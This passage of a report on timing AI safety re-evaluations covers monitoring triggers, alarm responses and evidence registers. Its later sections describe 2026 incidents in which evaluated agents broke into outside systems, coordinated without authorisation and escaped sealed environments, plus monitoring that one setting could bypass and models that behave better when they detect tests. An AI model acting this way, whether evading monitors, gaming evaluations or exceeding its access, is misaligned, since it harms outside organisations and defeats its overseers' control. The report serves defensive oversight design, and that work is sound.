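| Rate doubles from 6 to 12 a week | 7 weeks | 3.1 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| Rate rises by half, from 6 to 9 a week | 7 weeks | 13.5 weeks | 5.3 weeks |
| Silent change, rate stays at 6 | 7 weeks | Never, except through a false alarm | 7 weeks |

The last column assumes that the company runs an evaluation as soon as either rule requires one. If p is the weekly chance of an alarm and the next scheduled evaluation is k weeks away, the mean wait is (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p. Averaging this over all values of k from 1 to 13 gives the figures in the table.

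Some waits will be longer than the mean. The trigger has a less than 1% chance of missing a doubling for 13 weeks, but about a 37% chance of missing a rise to 9 for that long. The schedule never takes longer than 13 weeks. Replacing the single-week trigger with the CUSUM described earlier would cut the trigger's mean wait for a rise to 9 to about 7 weeks, the same as the schedule's.

In a year without changes, the schedule requires four evaluations, whereas the trigger leads to one only about every five years, because of a false alarm, if the normal rate is exactly 6. A schedule with evaluations that far apart would take 138 weeks on average to find a change. The trigger therefore needs far fewer full evaluations to find changes that affect the count, but the company has to pay for the weekly audit of 20,000 sessions.

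The comparison also makes the schedule look better than it is, because an evaluation may miss a small change in a rare behaviour. If the company ran 2,000 test sessions that resembled ordinary use, it would expect 0.6 unauthorised actions at the old rate and 0.9 after a 50% rise, too small a difference to detect reliably. If the evaluation caught the rise only half the time, the schedule's mean wait would grow from 7 weeks to 20, longer than the trigger's. The company should rely on monitoring to detect small changes in common signals and use its scheduled tests for what the audit cannot detect.

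### Clocks other than the calendar

A developer might prefer to measure the interval by something more closely tied to what makes an evaluation outdated, since the passage of time alone does not. Several early company frameworks used compute, but this mostly misses new tools and permissions.

Another option is to count updates instead of weeks. Suppose the coding company releases 40 updates a year, and each has a 5% chance of causing a change that only an evaluation would reveal. That gives the earlier rate of two such changes a year, and an evaluation every 10 weeks is one about every 8 updates. If the company doubles its pace to 80 updates a year, the best interval becomes about 7 weeks, or 11 updates. Evaluating every 10 weeks would then be too infrequent and every 8 updates too frequent, but either schedule would add only about 6% to the total cost.

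A more serious weakness of an update count is that, like Anthropic's six-month rule of 2024, it stops when the developer stops making changes, so the company also needs a calendar limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one AI provider that evaluates its systems every three months or when performance has grown sixfold, whichever comes first. The reviewers wanted the provider to define performance more clearly.

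A capability clock starts an evaluation after AI systems have improved by a set amount. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, then:

growth over m months = 2^(m/d)

With a doubling time of four months, task length grows by a factor of 2.8 in six months. If the doubling time fell to two months, task length would grow eightfold in the same period.

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present results for public models and warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, growth over six months would be 3.2-fold, and a developer who wanted to limit growth between evaluations to 2.8-fold would have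 to test every 5.4 months.

Faisal also reports that models did much worse on work that requires judgement, so an interval based on tasks with checkable answers may be too short for other work. Naam makes a similar objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. He also argues that the length of the research tasks OpenAI's models could complete inside the company grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

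The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days with a larger set of tasks, compared with 165 days using the old set. Growth over six months would be a factor of 2.6 on the new estimate and 2.1 on the old one. METR also said that few tasks in the new set were too hard for the latest models.

Progress differs between subjects too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The coding company would need to time its evaluations by progress on software tasks, because an overall index could rise even if models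 had improved only at mathematics.

Evaluations on an outside organization's schedule can also come late. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements may appear some time after a model's release, and that METR may skip some models. Developers also use unreleased models internally. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's study of Anthropic, the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times when recent internal models were included.

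A capability clock is most useful for a developer that keeps replacing its models or faces attackers who can use newer models. The coding company could test after 10 weeks, after 8 updates, or when it replaces the underlying model, whichever comes first. It should shorten the 10 weeks if outside progress makes attacks more likely.

### Different intervals for different parts

The claims in a safety case go out of date at different speeds, and a company does not have to test them all at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a deep assessment once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, reviews after events such as training runs and releases, and continuous automated monitoring of the system's behaviour and settings.

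Because of the square root in the formula, a part of the safety case that changes 16 times as often as another needs only four times as many checks, if C and h are the same for both. For example, the company should check a part that changes four times a year about every 7 weeks, and one that changes once every four years about every 30 weeks.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives reasons not to audit everything often. Formal audits can take several weeks, and their interviews and document requests take up the time of engineers and safety staff. Too many audits lead to "assurance fatigue". The paper therefore treats annual audits as the baseline and would reserve quarterly or half-yearly ones for the fastest-moving, highest-risk areas. It also cites an estimate that training compute doubles about every six months, so a frontier developer's training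 compute would grow about fourfold between annual audits.

### When outside evaluators should visit

Outside evaluators face an additional problem, because a developer can prepare for their visit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to time assessments in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

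| Timing | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc, when the developer agrees | Easy to arrange and useful for trying new methods | Gaps can be long, and developers may invite evaluators mainly when they expect good results |
| Periodic, such as every three months | Easier to plan, allows comparison over time and shows whether earlier faults stay fixed | Visits may come at the wrong time, and the developer can prepare for them |
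| Event-based, after an agreed trigger | Sends scarce evaluators where the risk has changed | Needs clear triggers and honest reporting, and may come only after harm |
| Unannounced, within an agreed period | Shows normal conditions and encourages good practice all year | Costly to arrange at short notice, so developers may refuse |

Most of the events Charnock and colleagues give as examples are change triggers, such as a large increase in capability, more inference compute, new tools or different permissions for internal agents. They also list serious incidents and evidence that a safeguard has failed. An out-of-range trigger would fit the last category, although they propose no numerical ranges. Many of these events are visible only inside the company, so evaluators would depend on the developer to report them. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that there is no agreement yet on how large a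 change must be to require a new assessment.

Unannounced visits are common in other fields. Charnock and colleagues give the examples of international nuclear safeguards, food and drug factory inspections, and food hygiene inspections in Britain. However, random timing makes detection slower on average. If the coding company's evaluators chose one week at random in each 13-week period, the mean time to find a change would rise from 7 weeks to about 8, and the longest possible wait from 13 weeks to 25. If they instead gave every week a 1 in 13 chance of a visit, the mean wait would be 13 weeks and the wait would have no upper limit.

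That delay is worth accepting if the developer can hide a problem when it knows evaluators are coming. Suppose the developer stops reviewing the agent's riskier actions to save money, but resumes its reviews the week before each scheduled visit. Evaluators who follow the schedule will never see the lapse, while random visits will eventually find it. Charnock and colleagues add that surprise is less useful where a developer would struggle to change what evaluators see. A developer could therefore keep its capability tests on a schedule and use spot checks for human review, permissions and record-keeping.

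Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or important changes and a detailed public report at least every quarter. They prefer this to any of the four as a permanent arrangement. Where it is not yet possible, they would accept periodic assessments with follow-up visits after agreed events. They want these assessments to last as long as the work requires, because a fixed end date can stop evaluators from pursuing an unexpected finding.

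American regulators already use resident inspectors in some industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear power plant, and bank supervisors maintain a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Inspectors who stay a long time get to know the systems and can check whether repairs last, but they may grow too close to the people they inspect. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having colleagues outside the company review their findings.

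The direct evidence from AI companies comes from two short, ad hoc assessments. In March 2026 one METR evaluator spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored its internal agents. METR found that changing one setting could relabel an agent's traffic and make it bypass the monitoring entirely. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. These cases show that inside access can reveal faults and that evaluators may need more time than planned. Nobody has tried both continuous assessment and quarterly visits, so there is no evidence yet on which finds more per dollar.

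The interval formula offers some support for a permanent team. Suppose three quarters of the cost of each assessment goes on contracts, security checks and learning how the company's systems work. A team that is already in place avoids most of that, so C falls to roughly a quarter and the best interval roughly halves, from about 10 weeks to about 5. The saving has to cover the cost of keeping the team there. A permanent team cannot test everything every day, so it still needs a schedule for each test and triggers for changing its plans.

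## What to do when a trigger fires

Suppose the coding company's weekly audit of 20,000 sessions confirms 15 unauthorised actions. That is above the plausible range of 1 to 13, so the trigger fires. If the company uses the two alarm levels described earlier, it responds to a count of 15 with a quick check, and does a full reassessment only if the check does not explain the count.

### Why an alarm starts an inquiry

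The high count could be due to chance, a fault in the audit, a pilot that underestimated the normal rate, or a real change in the agent or its users. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the company cannot determine from the count alone which one is right.

Suppose something doubles the agent's rate about twice a year. The odds that this happened in any given week are about 1 to 25. With the pilot's uncertainty included, a count of 15 is about 14 times as probable if the rate has doubled as if it has not. After the alarm:

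odds of a doubling = 1/25 × 14 = 0.56

This makes the probability of a real doubling 36%, up from 4% before the audit. The company would usually be wrong to withdraw the agent after a count like this, but if it ignored every such count, it would miss a real doubling about one time in three. A better baseline would make the alarm more informative. If the company knew that the normal rate was exactly 6, the probability would be 76%.

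Drug manufacturers face the same problem when a laboratory test puts a batch outside its specification. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2006, revised May 2022) sets out how the agency expects them to respond. The manufacturer has to look for the cause of a first bad result, though it does not automatically have to reject the batch. Even if it does reject the batch, it still has to investigate, because the same fault could affect other batches. Likewise, a company that took the coding agent offline would still need to investigate if it sold other products built on the same model.

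### The steps, in order

| Step | Who decides | Deadline | What closes the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the data and the monitor | Head of the audit team | 1 working day | A documented fault that explains the count, or a completed checklist that found none |
| 2. Judge severity | Safety lead on duty | Same day | A written grade for each confirmed action, based on the worst harm it could have caused |
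| 3. Decide on interim restrictions | Executive accountable for safety | 24 hours, or at once if the harm could be irreversible | A signed decision that states what the restriction blocks and when the executive will review it |
| 4. Identify the affected claims | Owner of the safety case | 3 working days | A list of the evidence that still holds and the evidence that needs new tests |
| 5. Rerun the relevant evaluations | Head of evaluations, with a reviewer from outside the product team | 2 weeks | Results compared with pass marks set before the tests |
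| 6. Decide | Executive accountable for safety | 2 working days after the results | A signed decision to resume, restrict, repair or withdraw |
| 7. Reset the range, or keep it | Same executive, on the statisticians' advice | Before normal use resumes | A calculation that an outsider can reproduce, or written reasons for keeping the old range |

These deadlines are examples for an agent that can do damage within hours. The first three steps overlap because the safety lead can judge how bad the 15 actions were without knowing what caused them. If a deadline passes without a decision, any restriction should stay in force, so nobody can restore normal use by delaying.

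The same steps apply when a person raises the alarm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Someone should also check on the first day whether the law requires the company to report any of the actions as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act allows 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Signatories of the EU code of practice must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*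 (2025). Fifteen unauthorised actions that harmed nobody would usually not count as serious or critical safety incidents under these rules.

### Checking the data without explaining them away

The FDA wants laboratories to check the measurement first, while they still have the material they tested. The supervisor goes through the method with the analyst, checks the instruments and recalculates the result. A laboratory may discard a result only if it documents an event that could reasonably have caused that result.

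The coding company should save the session logs and the current version of its flagging software before anyone repairs anything. The audit team can then check how many sessions it really examined, whether anyone changed the software or the definition of an unauthorised action, and whether the logs contain duplicates. A second auditor should judge the 15 cases without seeing the first auditor's reasons.

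FDA inspectors found firms that repeated a test until it passed and then ignored the failures. The agency calls this "testing into compliance" and expects each laboratory to set the maximum number of retests in advance. The coding company could likewise limit itself to one extra audit of 20,000 different sessions from the same week.

Suppose the extra audit finds 7 unauthorised actions. The company must add the 7 to the original 15 rather than replace it, which gives 22 in 40,000 sessions. That total is inside the range of 4 to 23 for an audit of that size, but it is still about four times as probable at double the normal rate as at the normal rate. The probability of a doubling has fallen from 36% to about 15%, which is still above the original 4%. The company could reasonably impose only a mild restriction and watch the next few counts closely.

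The FDA opposes averaging a bad result with its retests. Suppose a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the labelled amount, and a first result of 89% is followed by retests of 90% and 91%. The average passes, even though the retests tend to confirm that the drug is weak. Adding up audit counts is easier to defend, because each audit covers different sessions and chance affects both. The company should still report the two counts separately, since a large gap could point to a fault in one of the audits.

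When an inquiry finds neither a fault nor a cause, the FDA expects the bad result to count fully in the decision. In its example, a batch tests at 89.5% and then at about 99% in seven retests, with no sign of a problem in the laboratory or the factory. The manufacturer might release that batch, but only after a full investigation. The FDA also regards frequent laboratory errors as a warning about training, equipment or careless work. Similarly, an AI company that attributes half its alarms to logging errors has a monitoring problem to fix.

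### When to restrict use before the cause is known

The company should restrict the agent during the inquiry if:

probability of a real change × daily harm prevented > daily cost of the restriction

Suppose a doubled rate would cause $50,000 of harm a day. With a 36% probability of doubling, the expected harm is $18,000 a day. Requiring a customer's approval before the agent uses any stored password might cost $10,000 a day in lost work, so the company should require approval if that would prevent most of the harm. Taking the product offline might cost $200,000 a day, which these figures would not justify. Over a ten-day inquiry, the approval rule would waste $100,000 if the alarm were false, whereas waiting would cause $500,000 of harm if the rate had really doubled.

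This calculation works poorly for harm that nobody can undo, or that could bankrupt a customer in an afternoon. For those cases, the company should decide before launch which findings lead to an immediate restriction. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for connecting evidence about an AI system to decisions about its use, offers some defaults:

- If a serious harm has already occurred, the organisation stops the system until it has reviewed the case.
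- If a safeguard against serious harm fails a retest, the decision goes to a higher authority. If that safeguard was the only barrier, the system stops.
- If a signal crosses its threshold without harm, the decision goes to the person responsible for the risk.
- If reviewers cannot keep up with the alarms, that also goes to a higher authority, because nobody is monitoring a signal that nobody reviews.

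An interim restriction should block the suspected route to harm. Srivastava points out that limiting a system to a small share of its users reduces the scale of a failure but does not prevent it. If the coding agent is misusing passwords, cutting off 95% of its customers leaves the other 5% exposed. An approval check that the agent cannot bypass would protect every customer.

Measure 4.2 of the EU code of practice (reproduced on an unofficial website by Zacherl, 2025, in *Code of Practice*) also provides for restrictions. If a developer concludes that a model's systemic risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add protections and assess the risks again. A developer may not have reached that conclusion on the first day of an inquiry. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*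 (2026) gives better guidance for this earlier period. It recommends narrowing the use of a system or withholding reliance on it when the evidence is insufficient, and asking for stronger evidence where the consequences are more serious.

### Which evidence still holds

Repeating every evaluation whenever a trigger fires would be slow, and much of the work would retest things that had not changed. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) favours repeating only the affected checks, but warns that outdated evidence can look current unless someone has recorded what it depends on.

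R-BED's answer is a register of evidence. Each entry names the claim it supports, the exact configuration tested, the owner, a date for review and, optionally, a date when the evidence expires. It also lists the components on which the evidence depends, such as the model, prompts, tools and permissions, and labels each dependency critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence depends on that label and on the size of the change:

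| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

*Review* means a person confirms the evidence still holds. *Retest* means the organisation may rely on the evidence for its existing permission to operate until a stated deadline, but not for any new decision. *Invalid* means the evidence no longer supports its claim, which becomes unresolved. Srivastava calls this approach *proportional invalidation*. A larger change or a more important dependency requires a stronger response, and evidence that does not depend on the changed component stays in use.

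Srivastava demonstrates the table on an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A small edit to the agent's prompt affects none of the four pieces of evidence. A major change to the model invalidates the test showing that a server blocks oversized refunds. It also requires retesting a second piece of evidence and reviewing a third, but does not affect the fourth.

Other rules in R-BED stop an organisation from benefiting from gaps in the register. If an entry lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest. Permission to operate cannot last longer than the evidence behind it. But the table does not cover a long series of small patches, so Srivastava advises organisations to set their own limit on accumulated change.

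A team can avoid a retest by calling a new tool a patch, and the team that built the tool has a reason to do so. Aviation puts the burden of proof on the applicant. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, a standard for software tools used in aircraft certification, under which a change invalidates earlier evidence unless the applicant shows that the evidence still holds. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI-assisted engineering. It adds "unknown" as a possible outcome and allows engineers to reuse evidence only after checking all its dependencies and finding them unchanged.

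Unlike the events in R-BED's table, an out-of-range alarm doesn't at first show what changed, or whether anything did. The company has to start by treating the claim tested by the signal as unresolved. Once it finds the cause, it can look up how that cause affects the rest of its evidence. If it finds no cause, it should rerun the evaluations behind the unresolved claim and any other claim that relies on it.

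Srivastava, an independent researcher, says that nobody has empirically validated R-BED and calls its timetables illustrative. For the highest-priority risks, they include a daily check of the signals, a weekly human review, a monthly retest of safeguards and a 90-day limit on permission to operate. He lists seven hypotheses for testing, including that teams could maintain the register at an acceptable cost. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that AI agents need a process for deciding when a change after release requires a new evaluation, but treats the technical methods as an open question.

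### When to redraw the range

Adding the alarming data to the baseline is the easiest way to stop an alarm from recurring, but it makes later increases harder to detect. The pilot found 12 unauthorised actions in two weeks. If the company adds the week with 15, the baseline becomes 27 in three weeks, and the same formula gives a range of 3 to 17, so a count of 15 no longer fires the trigger. If the rate then doubled from 6 to 12 a week, the company would have only a 6% chance of detecting it in the first week, compared with 32% under the old range.

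Only a reassessment or a change in how the company measures the signal can justify a new range. After a reassessment, the company must revise its safety argument before it changes the range. If the evidence shows that 9 actions a week is the agent's normal rate, the company must first explain why 9 is acceptable, so that it isn't widening the range just to avoid alarms.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating thresholds, baselines and triggers at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after model updates, changes to safety filters or significant shifts in the data. They want organisations to log and validate each recalibration decision. They also recommend counting false and missed alarms, storing the records so that tampering is detectable, and never letting noise-reduction rules hide severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly. They offer the guidelines as a starting point and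 have not tested them.

Monthly recalibration suits a classifier whose false flags are exhausting its reviewers. It is risky for a plausible range, because the range could rise along with a slow increase in the monitored rate. At 5% a month, the rate would be about 80% higher after a year without ever looking unusual. Sidhu and colleagues list a significant shift in the data as a reason to recalibrate, but that shift may also be exactly what the trigger is supposed to detect. The company can review its range every quarter, but it should be free to leave the range unchanged.

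### The same count with two different causes

In both of the following cases, the audit reports 15 unauthorised actions on a Monday. The safety lead reviews them and finds that several involved stored passwords. The executive then requires the agent to get a customer's approval before using a stored password, starting that evening.

In the first case, the cause is a logging fault. An update the week before had stopped the logging software from recording permissions that customers granted during a session. On Tuesday, an engineer compares the audit logs with the customers' own settings. The first three actions she checks turn out to have had permission, which reduces the count to 12 and puts it back in range. She checks the rest anyway, because stopping at a convenient answer would be another form of testing into compliance. Of the 15 actions, 10 had permission, which leaves 5.

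The audit team then repairs the software and runs the whole week's sample through it again, in case the fault had also hidden some actions. It finds none. The engineer replays an old session through both versions of the software and reproduces the error, so the company has the documented cause it needs to correct the count. On Wednesday evening, the executive lifts the restriction, which has cost about $20,000. Nobody needs to re-evaluate the agent, but the team repeats its test with planted examples because that test relies on the logs. The range stays at 1 to 13, and the record includes both the original 15 and the corrected 5.

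The second case is a *real change*. The logs are accurate, and a second auditor confirms all 15 actions. The extra audit finds 13 more, for a total of 28 in 40,000 sessions, which is above the upper limit of 23. Most of the actions came from customers using a connector that the company had released ten days before the alarm. The connector lets the agent read configuration files, and the agent had been using passwords it found there. On Tuesday, the executive turns the connector off for everyone, which blocks this route to the passwords more reliably than asking for approval would.

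By Thursday, the owner of the safety case has gone through the evidence. The company had labelled the connector a minor change to the agent's tools. The pilot count depends critically on those tools, so even a minor change should have led to a retest before release. The alarm also suggests that the label was wrong. If the owner relabels the connector as a major change, the pilot count is no longer valid evidence for a system that includes the connector. The test with planted examples needs repeating because the tools are relevant to it. Measurements of how long programmers spend reviewing code need only a review.

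The engineers move the passwords behind a separate service that checks permissions without relying on the agent's judgement. The evaluation team wants 95% confidence that the agent gets past this service in fewer than 1% of attempts. Srivastava calculates that this takes 299 independent trials without the agent getting past the service. The team runs 300, and the agent succeeds in 4. The engineers repair the service, and the agent fails in all of 300 new trials. The second run is not testing into compliance, because the system changed between the two runs, the team used new tasks and the record includes both results.

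The executive then restores the connector for a tenth of its customers. The company audits 20,000 of their sessions a week separately, because a rise in such a small group could go unnoticed in the main audit. Over four weeks, the weekly counts of unauthorised actions are 7, 5, 8 and 6, close to the pilot's average. The executive restores the connector for everyone and keeps the old range. If the counts had settled at around 10, most would still have been in range, but the total would have been about 40 instead of the expected 24. The company would then have had to reduce the rate or make a new argument that 10 a week was safe.

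## How triggers and schedules fail

The coding company dealt with both alarms within days because its audit measured what had gone wrong and its staff had deadlines for responding. AI developers did worse in 2026. When their agents broke into other organisations' systems, the developers took between nine days and three or four months to find out.

### Detection delay in 2026

OpenAI's technical report covers the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic has published an account of its own three incidents. The dates for the Medicare statistics portal, an Australian government website, come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays OpenAI's account and press reports.

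| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April |
| Developer learned of it | 20 July | Mid-August | 23–24 July |
| Delay | 9 days | About 8 weeks | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Developer told those affected | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July |
| What led to the discovery | Security alert on 19 July, then contact with Hugging Face | Review of old activity after the Hugging Face breach | Review of old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |

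OpenAI had warnings well before the Hugging Face breach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw unauthorized internet access and an agent exchanging messages with other agents. On 27 June, responders traced an alert from a security tool to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, another alert led responders to a serious compromise of an internal software service, which they took offline and rebuilt. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the early hours of 8 July agents were on the internet again.

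OpenAI was not monitoring the models' reasoning in these runs, but the unauthorised internet access was a usable signal. The environment was supposed to be sealed off, so a trigger set off by any such access would have led to a reassessment in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Stopping the evaluations after the 27 June alert could have gained two weeks.

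A fixed schedule would have been less reliable. If the environment's security had been tested every 13 weeks, there would have been only about a 50% chance of a test between late May and the breach. That test would have helped only if the testers had found the same weaknesses as the agents did.

These comparisons benefit from hindsight, since security teams also see many alerts that come to nothing. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the explanation of why the June run continued comes from OpenAI alone.

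When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, it identified six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The evidence was in its transcripts, but Anthropic had no alarm to flag it. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 95% chance would have required about 55,000 runs. A monthly search of every transcript for internet access could have cut the delay in finding them to about a month, and an automatic check for connections from supposedly offline machines could have cut it to minutes.

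Nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government noticed the access to the Medicare portal in June. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected it. A monthly review at OpenAI might have found the access by mid-July, but it might also have missed it, because OpenAI got better at searching for this kind of behaviour only after studying the Hugging Face breach.

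Once OpenAI knew, it took nearly four more weeks to email a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. According to Bot Mutiny, the company had wanted to finish its investigation first and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after identifying its incidents. A reassessment policy should therefore set a deadline for telling outsiders that applies even if the investigation is unfinished.

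Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with an anomaly-detection system that uses a language model to sort security data, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruders had moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day.

No rule set in advance prompted OpenAI's review of its older activity or Anthropic's review. A developer could make such reviews routine by searching its records whenever it or another company has a serious incident.

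### Triggers that stay silent

A company that monitors the wrong signals learns about its problems from other sources. It can check for this by recording whether an alarm, a scheduled test, a customer or an outsider revealed each problem. If alarms revealed few of them, the company needs different signals and, until it has them, more frequent scheduled evaluations.

A plausible range can also be so wide that nothing ever leaves it. With 20 signals and the alarm set at 14, the coding company should expect about four false alarms a year. If the signals are independent, the probability of having none is about 2%. A year without alarms would therefore suggest that some ranges are too wide or that part of the monitoring has stopped working. If the signals tend to move together, a year without alarms is more likely and is weaker evidence of either problem.

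The company can test the trigger with a drill, in which it doubles the number of unauthorised actions in a few weeks of past data, runs the trigger on that data, and measures how long the alarm takes. This drill tests only the arithmetic, so the company still needs the planted examples to test its auditors.

### Alarms that change nothing

If a company adds every week that triggers an alarm to its baseline, the alarm soon becomes almost useless. Adding the week with 15 unauthorised actions would raise the top of the coding company's range from 13 to 17, and adding a later week with 18 would raise it to 19. The weekly chance of detecting a doubled rate would then be only about 2%.

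A reviewer can spot this by comparing changes to the range with changes to the safety case. If the company has widened the range after each alarm without revising its argument for why the higher rate is safe, it is probably just avoiding alarms. Keeping the original range on the chart next to the current one makes the drift obvious, even to a manager who never reads the calculation.

People can also see an alarm and decide that it doesn't matter, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. OpenAI is now writing rules that require a specific response to particular kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to get past a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. It is also building a system that ends an evaluation if the staff it alerts do not respond quickly.

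The automatic stop would not have helped in June, because the staff did respond but judged the alert to be less serious than it was. A rule based on severity would have helped only if the staff had not been the ones judging severity, and such a rule will also stop evaluations for false alarms. That is acceptable for an internal test, where a false alarm wastes some hours of computing, but harder to accept for a product that customers depend on.

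OpenAI also found that its incident response leaders had not understood the significance of the agents' messages before the breach. A company can check for this weakness by counting how many alarms end with a decision by the on-call team and how many reach someone with authority over the whole programme.

### Many small changes

A change trigger fails if a developer makes many changes that are each too small to set it off. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a system that a company assesses in January and then alters every day in February through further training, new tools and new ways of working. By March the system may be able to do much more than it could in January. If the company judges each change immaterial, no rule requires the company to tell anyone.

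Kwon and Casper focus mainly on systems that companies use internally. These systems have no public releases to prompt a review, and one assessed system can turn into several variants that develop separately. The state laws and the EU code let the developer judge whether a change matters. The quarterly reports that California and New York require would eventually cover the altered system, but only in a summary. Kwon and Casper compare such reports to "periodic snapshots of moving targets".

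Suppose the coding company reviews any update that it expects to raise the rate of unauthorised actions by more than 10%. It releases 40 updates in a year, and each raises the rate by 2%:

rate after 40 updates = 6 × 1.02^40 = 13 a week

The rate has more than doubled without a review. If the company had compared each update with the version it last evaluated, instead of with the previous update, the fifth update would have exceeded the limit, because five 2% increases compound to 10.4%.

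The company could not measure a 2% rise in a count of 6 a week. It would have to set a limit on something it can count, such as the number of updates, new tools or permissions since the last evaluation. Buhl and colleagues' margin for further training is a limit of this kind. Any such limit is partly arbitrary, because forty harmless corrections could reach the limit and one badly chosen permission could do more damage than all of them.

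Another remedy is to agree on the changes beforehand. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco point to FDA guidance on medical devices that use AI. Under that guidance, a company files a plan in advance that describes the expected modifications and how it will validate each one. This works for changes the company foresees. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several apparently unrelated changes made over days or weeks, and a plan that validates each change separately could miss those gaps. The company therefore also needs to test the combined system from time to time.

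### Systems that recognise a test

Some models can tell when someone is testing them. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model in which the rate of remarks showing such awareness rose from 2% to over 20% during one training run. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it could pass the same evaluation every quarter. If it can also tell which sessions people monitor, the monitoring signals will look normal too. Combining a trigger with a schedule then gives no protection, because both rely on behaviour the model has adjusted.

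A gap between test results and ordinary use is the clearest warning. The coding company finds about 6 unauthorised actions in 20,000 ordinary sessions. If 20,000 closely matching test sessions produced none, the company should be suspicious, because the pilot data put the probability of that result below 1%. The comparison requires a trustworthy audit of ordinary use, and it would fail if the agent behaved equally well in both settings whenever it thought someone was watching.

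A developer can also test versions of the model from different stages of training. Charnock and colleagues explain that signs of covert misbehaviour can increase during training and then disappear from view, so a test of the finished model may miss them. Automated tests can still fail. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in a model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

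More realistic tests should be harder for models to recognise, but a model that has met many of them may have more reason to doubt that anything is real. In Anthropic's incidents, the models mistook real systems for part of an exercise. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. Mythos 5 at first recognised that its planned action would be a real attack if the internet was real, then convinced itself that the internet was not real. Anthropic suggests that a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents, and evaluators can add that instruction without making the test less realistic.

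### Schedules that fall behind

At OpenAI, 60 days passed between the agents' first message to one another on 12 May and the breach of Hugging Face, so a quarterly evaluation could easily have missed the whole sequence. The breach began four days after the evaluations resumed on 7 July, and no practical schedule of full evaluations would have been fast enough to catch it.

An interval between evaluations is probably too long if the developer has replaced the tested version by the time the results are ready, or if each evaluation finds several unrelated changes that nobody had noticed. Charnock and colleagues warn that findings about a developer's internal monitoring go out of date quickly because the monitoring changes along with the systems it covers.

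OpenAI recommends having AI agents continuously attack a company's own systems to check that essential protections still work. This would shorten the interval between checks to hours for the protections it covers. But the attacking agents can break into systems, so the company has to contain and monitor them as carefully as the models it is testing.

### Tests that stop measuring the risk

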